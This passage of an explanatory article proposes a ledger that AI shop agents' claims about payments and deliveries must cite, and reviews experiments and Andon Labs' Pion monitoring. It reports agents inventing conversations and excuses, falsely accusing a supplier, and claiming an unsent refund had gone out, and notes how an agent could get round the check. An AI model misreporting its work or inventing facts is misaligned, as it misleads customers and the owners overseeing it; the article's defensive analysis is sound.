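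Every statement by the agent about money or delivery would have to refer to an entry in the shop's records. Preferably, the software would fill in the facts instead of the agent. If a customer asked about an order of mugs, the agent would choose the entry for that order, and the software would insert "shipped on Thursday" into the reply. If no entry existed, the software would hold the message and alert a person. The owners would enter the shop's payment handle once, and the software would insert it in the same way.

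The design would have different effects on four of the errors described earlier.

| Error | Would the design stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius's Venmo account | Yes, in written messages | The software inserts the handle that the owners entered |
| Claudius's talk with "Sarah" | Probably not | The claim was about a conversation |
| Counting an order as arrived too early | Yes | The order stays at "shipped" until the goods arrive |
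| Luna's tea order | Only if the check also covers speech | The ledger contains no order for tea |

The rule for payment details would work even if the owners forgot to enter the handle, because the software would have nothing to insert and would alert them. The agent could still get around it, for example by telling a customer to search for the shop's name in the app. The daily comparison would then give the owners a second chance to notice. If 12 cans at $3 each left the fridge and only $24 came in, they would know within a day that $12 was missing. They would not know whether four customers had paid a stranger or had not paid, but a receipt from one of them would answer that.

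The rule would catch "Sarah" only if it also covered past conversations, so that Claudius could not mention one without linking to a stored message. That is feasible for chat and email. The invented visit to Evergreen Terrace would need another rule, and nobody could list in advance everything an agent might invent. Requiring an agent to cite an entry for every sentence would also make it tedious to deal with. The promise to deliver goods in a blazer would be easier to catch because it concerned a delivery.

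In the early-arrival case, the agent might still send its sub-agent to fetch the goods too soon. But the ledger would show that the order was still on its way, which would explain the failed restock without assuming that the supplier was dishonest. Once the goods arrived, the entry would also contradict an accusation like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku made against Adrian Everett.

The claim about the tea order would be harder to stop if Luna made it by phone. The software would have to check each sentence before the voice model spoke it. That would add a pause, and Andon Labs reportedly chose the model for its speed. A simpler solution would be to let the voice model read out entries and take messages, but not answer other questions about orders.

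### What the ledger would still get wrong

A claim from a customer should not count as an outside event. During a vote to name Claudius's manager, one employee said that their whole part of Anthropic had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted this without evidence, and a ledger that treated chat messages as events would have recorded all those votes. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had become chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

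Suppliers can also be wrong or dishonest. Futurism quotes Andon Labs on a Vending-Bench 2 run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before getting an order specification, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. If the software released payments only after suppliers confirmed their orders, a closed company would probably never receive the money. A dishonest supplier could still confirm the order, take the payment and send nothing, but the agent would not offer the missing goods to customers.

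The ledger would guard against lies in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 could not have told Bonnie that her $3.50 refund had gone out unless the ledger had an entry from the bank. But the software would not make the agent pay her. For that, it would have to record each refund as a debt when the agent promised it, and show overdue debts to a person.

These checks would not catch bad judgment, because an unwise order can be genuine. If Luna bought another case of candles it didn't need, the ledger would still record the purchase correctly.

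The daily count also costs $5 if a clerk on $20 an hour spends 15 minutes counting the shelves. That is about $150 a month, or 2% of Andon Market's rent. A clerk may skip the count, as one of Luna's sometimes did with the back room, and that would leave errors in place for another day.

Holding messages for a person to review causes delays, and the agent may react badly to waiting, as one did in the "nuclear payment" crisis. When a message is held, the customer should get a plain reply, such as "a person will confirm this today", so that the agent doesn't invent an answer in the meantime.

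### Tests of agents that met doubts or outside checks

Two experiments from late 2026 help show why the software should hold a doubtful message without waiting for the agent to ask for help, though neither tested a ledger.

*ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026) reports on a test that *No Hacks* ran in November. Slobodan Manić had nine models choose Christmas presents from made-up online catalogues. In 3,240 of the 6,156 simulated purchases, one of the offers was fake and looked too good to be true. For example, a $6 candle had 39,000 reviews and a perfect rating, while similar candles cost $24 to $40. The models bought the fake in 1,202 of those 3,240 purchases, or 37%.

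In 315 cases, the model wrote that the offer looked suspicious, but it still bought the fake in 137 of them (43%). A model can express a doubt without acting on it, as gpt-oss-20b did before it named the pricing team. Models asked the user questions only ten times, and never asked for someone to check the price. Software that blocked the purchase whenever the model expressed suspicion would have prevented those 137 purchases, but not the other 1,065.

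How often the agents bought the fake depended heavily on the model and the wording of the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never bought it in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 216 times. The models chose the fake in 19% of cases when the user expressed no preference and in 53% when the user asked for the best value. An owner who tells an agent to find bargains may therefore need stronger checks. The models accepted false information from a seller and did not invent it themselves. They also ran without the extra checks that the companies' own shopping apps may include.

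In the other experiment, by Vals AI, six assistants tried to get a £350 refund for a cancelled train after the deadline for claims had passed. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reports that all six asked the passenger's simulated bank to reverse the payment. The bank required her to verify her identity, which the assistants could not do for her. They sent it 152 messages in total but never got it to open a dispute.

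The bank's check worked because it required something the assistants could not supply by writing another message. But it also prompted new inventions, as when Gemini 3.8 Flash told the bank that the customer was abroad, and later that she was somewhere remote with poor phone reception. A shop would invite similar inventions if it held an agent's message because of a missing entry and then accepted the agent's explanation for it.

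The user had told the assistants to try everything, which probably encouraged such excuses. Vals AI tested each model only once, and Gemini identified its run as a test while it was under way. Neither experiment compared agents with and without a check, so the results do not show how often checks prevent invented facts or how much it costs to prevent each one.

### Safeguards on Andon Labs' platform

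Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform it uses to run its own shops, to outsiders on 14 September 2026 as a research preview. Pion's agents can use email, a phone, a web browser, a secure computer and banking services. An agent that pays an imaginary debt could lose real money unless a person has to approve the payment.

Andon Labs presents automated monitoring as the main protection. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) says the company acknowledges that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report on the launch, says the company calls such monitoring its top priority. To catch invented facts, the monitors would need access to bank and delivery records as well as the agents' messages.

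The French report also cites Andon Labs' view that some strange behavior will disappear as models get smarter, but that some, such as collusion and deception, may get worse. It puts the email to the FBI in the first group. Better models may well stop misreading delivery dates, but they will still need someone to give them the shop's payment handle.

According to iXBT's *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), owners on Pion can step in at any level but normally deal with Andonos, an agent that supervises the others and passes on updates. If an owner asks whether a supplier has received its money, the answer may therefore be one agent's summary of another's report. The owner can avoid relying on either agent by getting statements directly from the bank.
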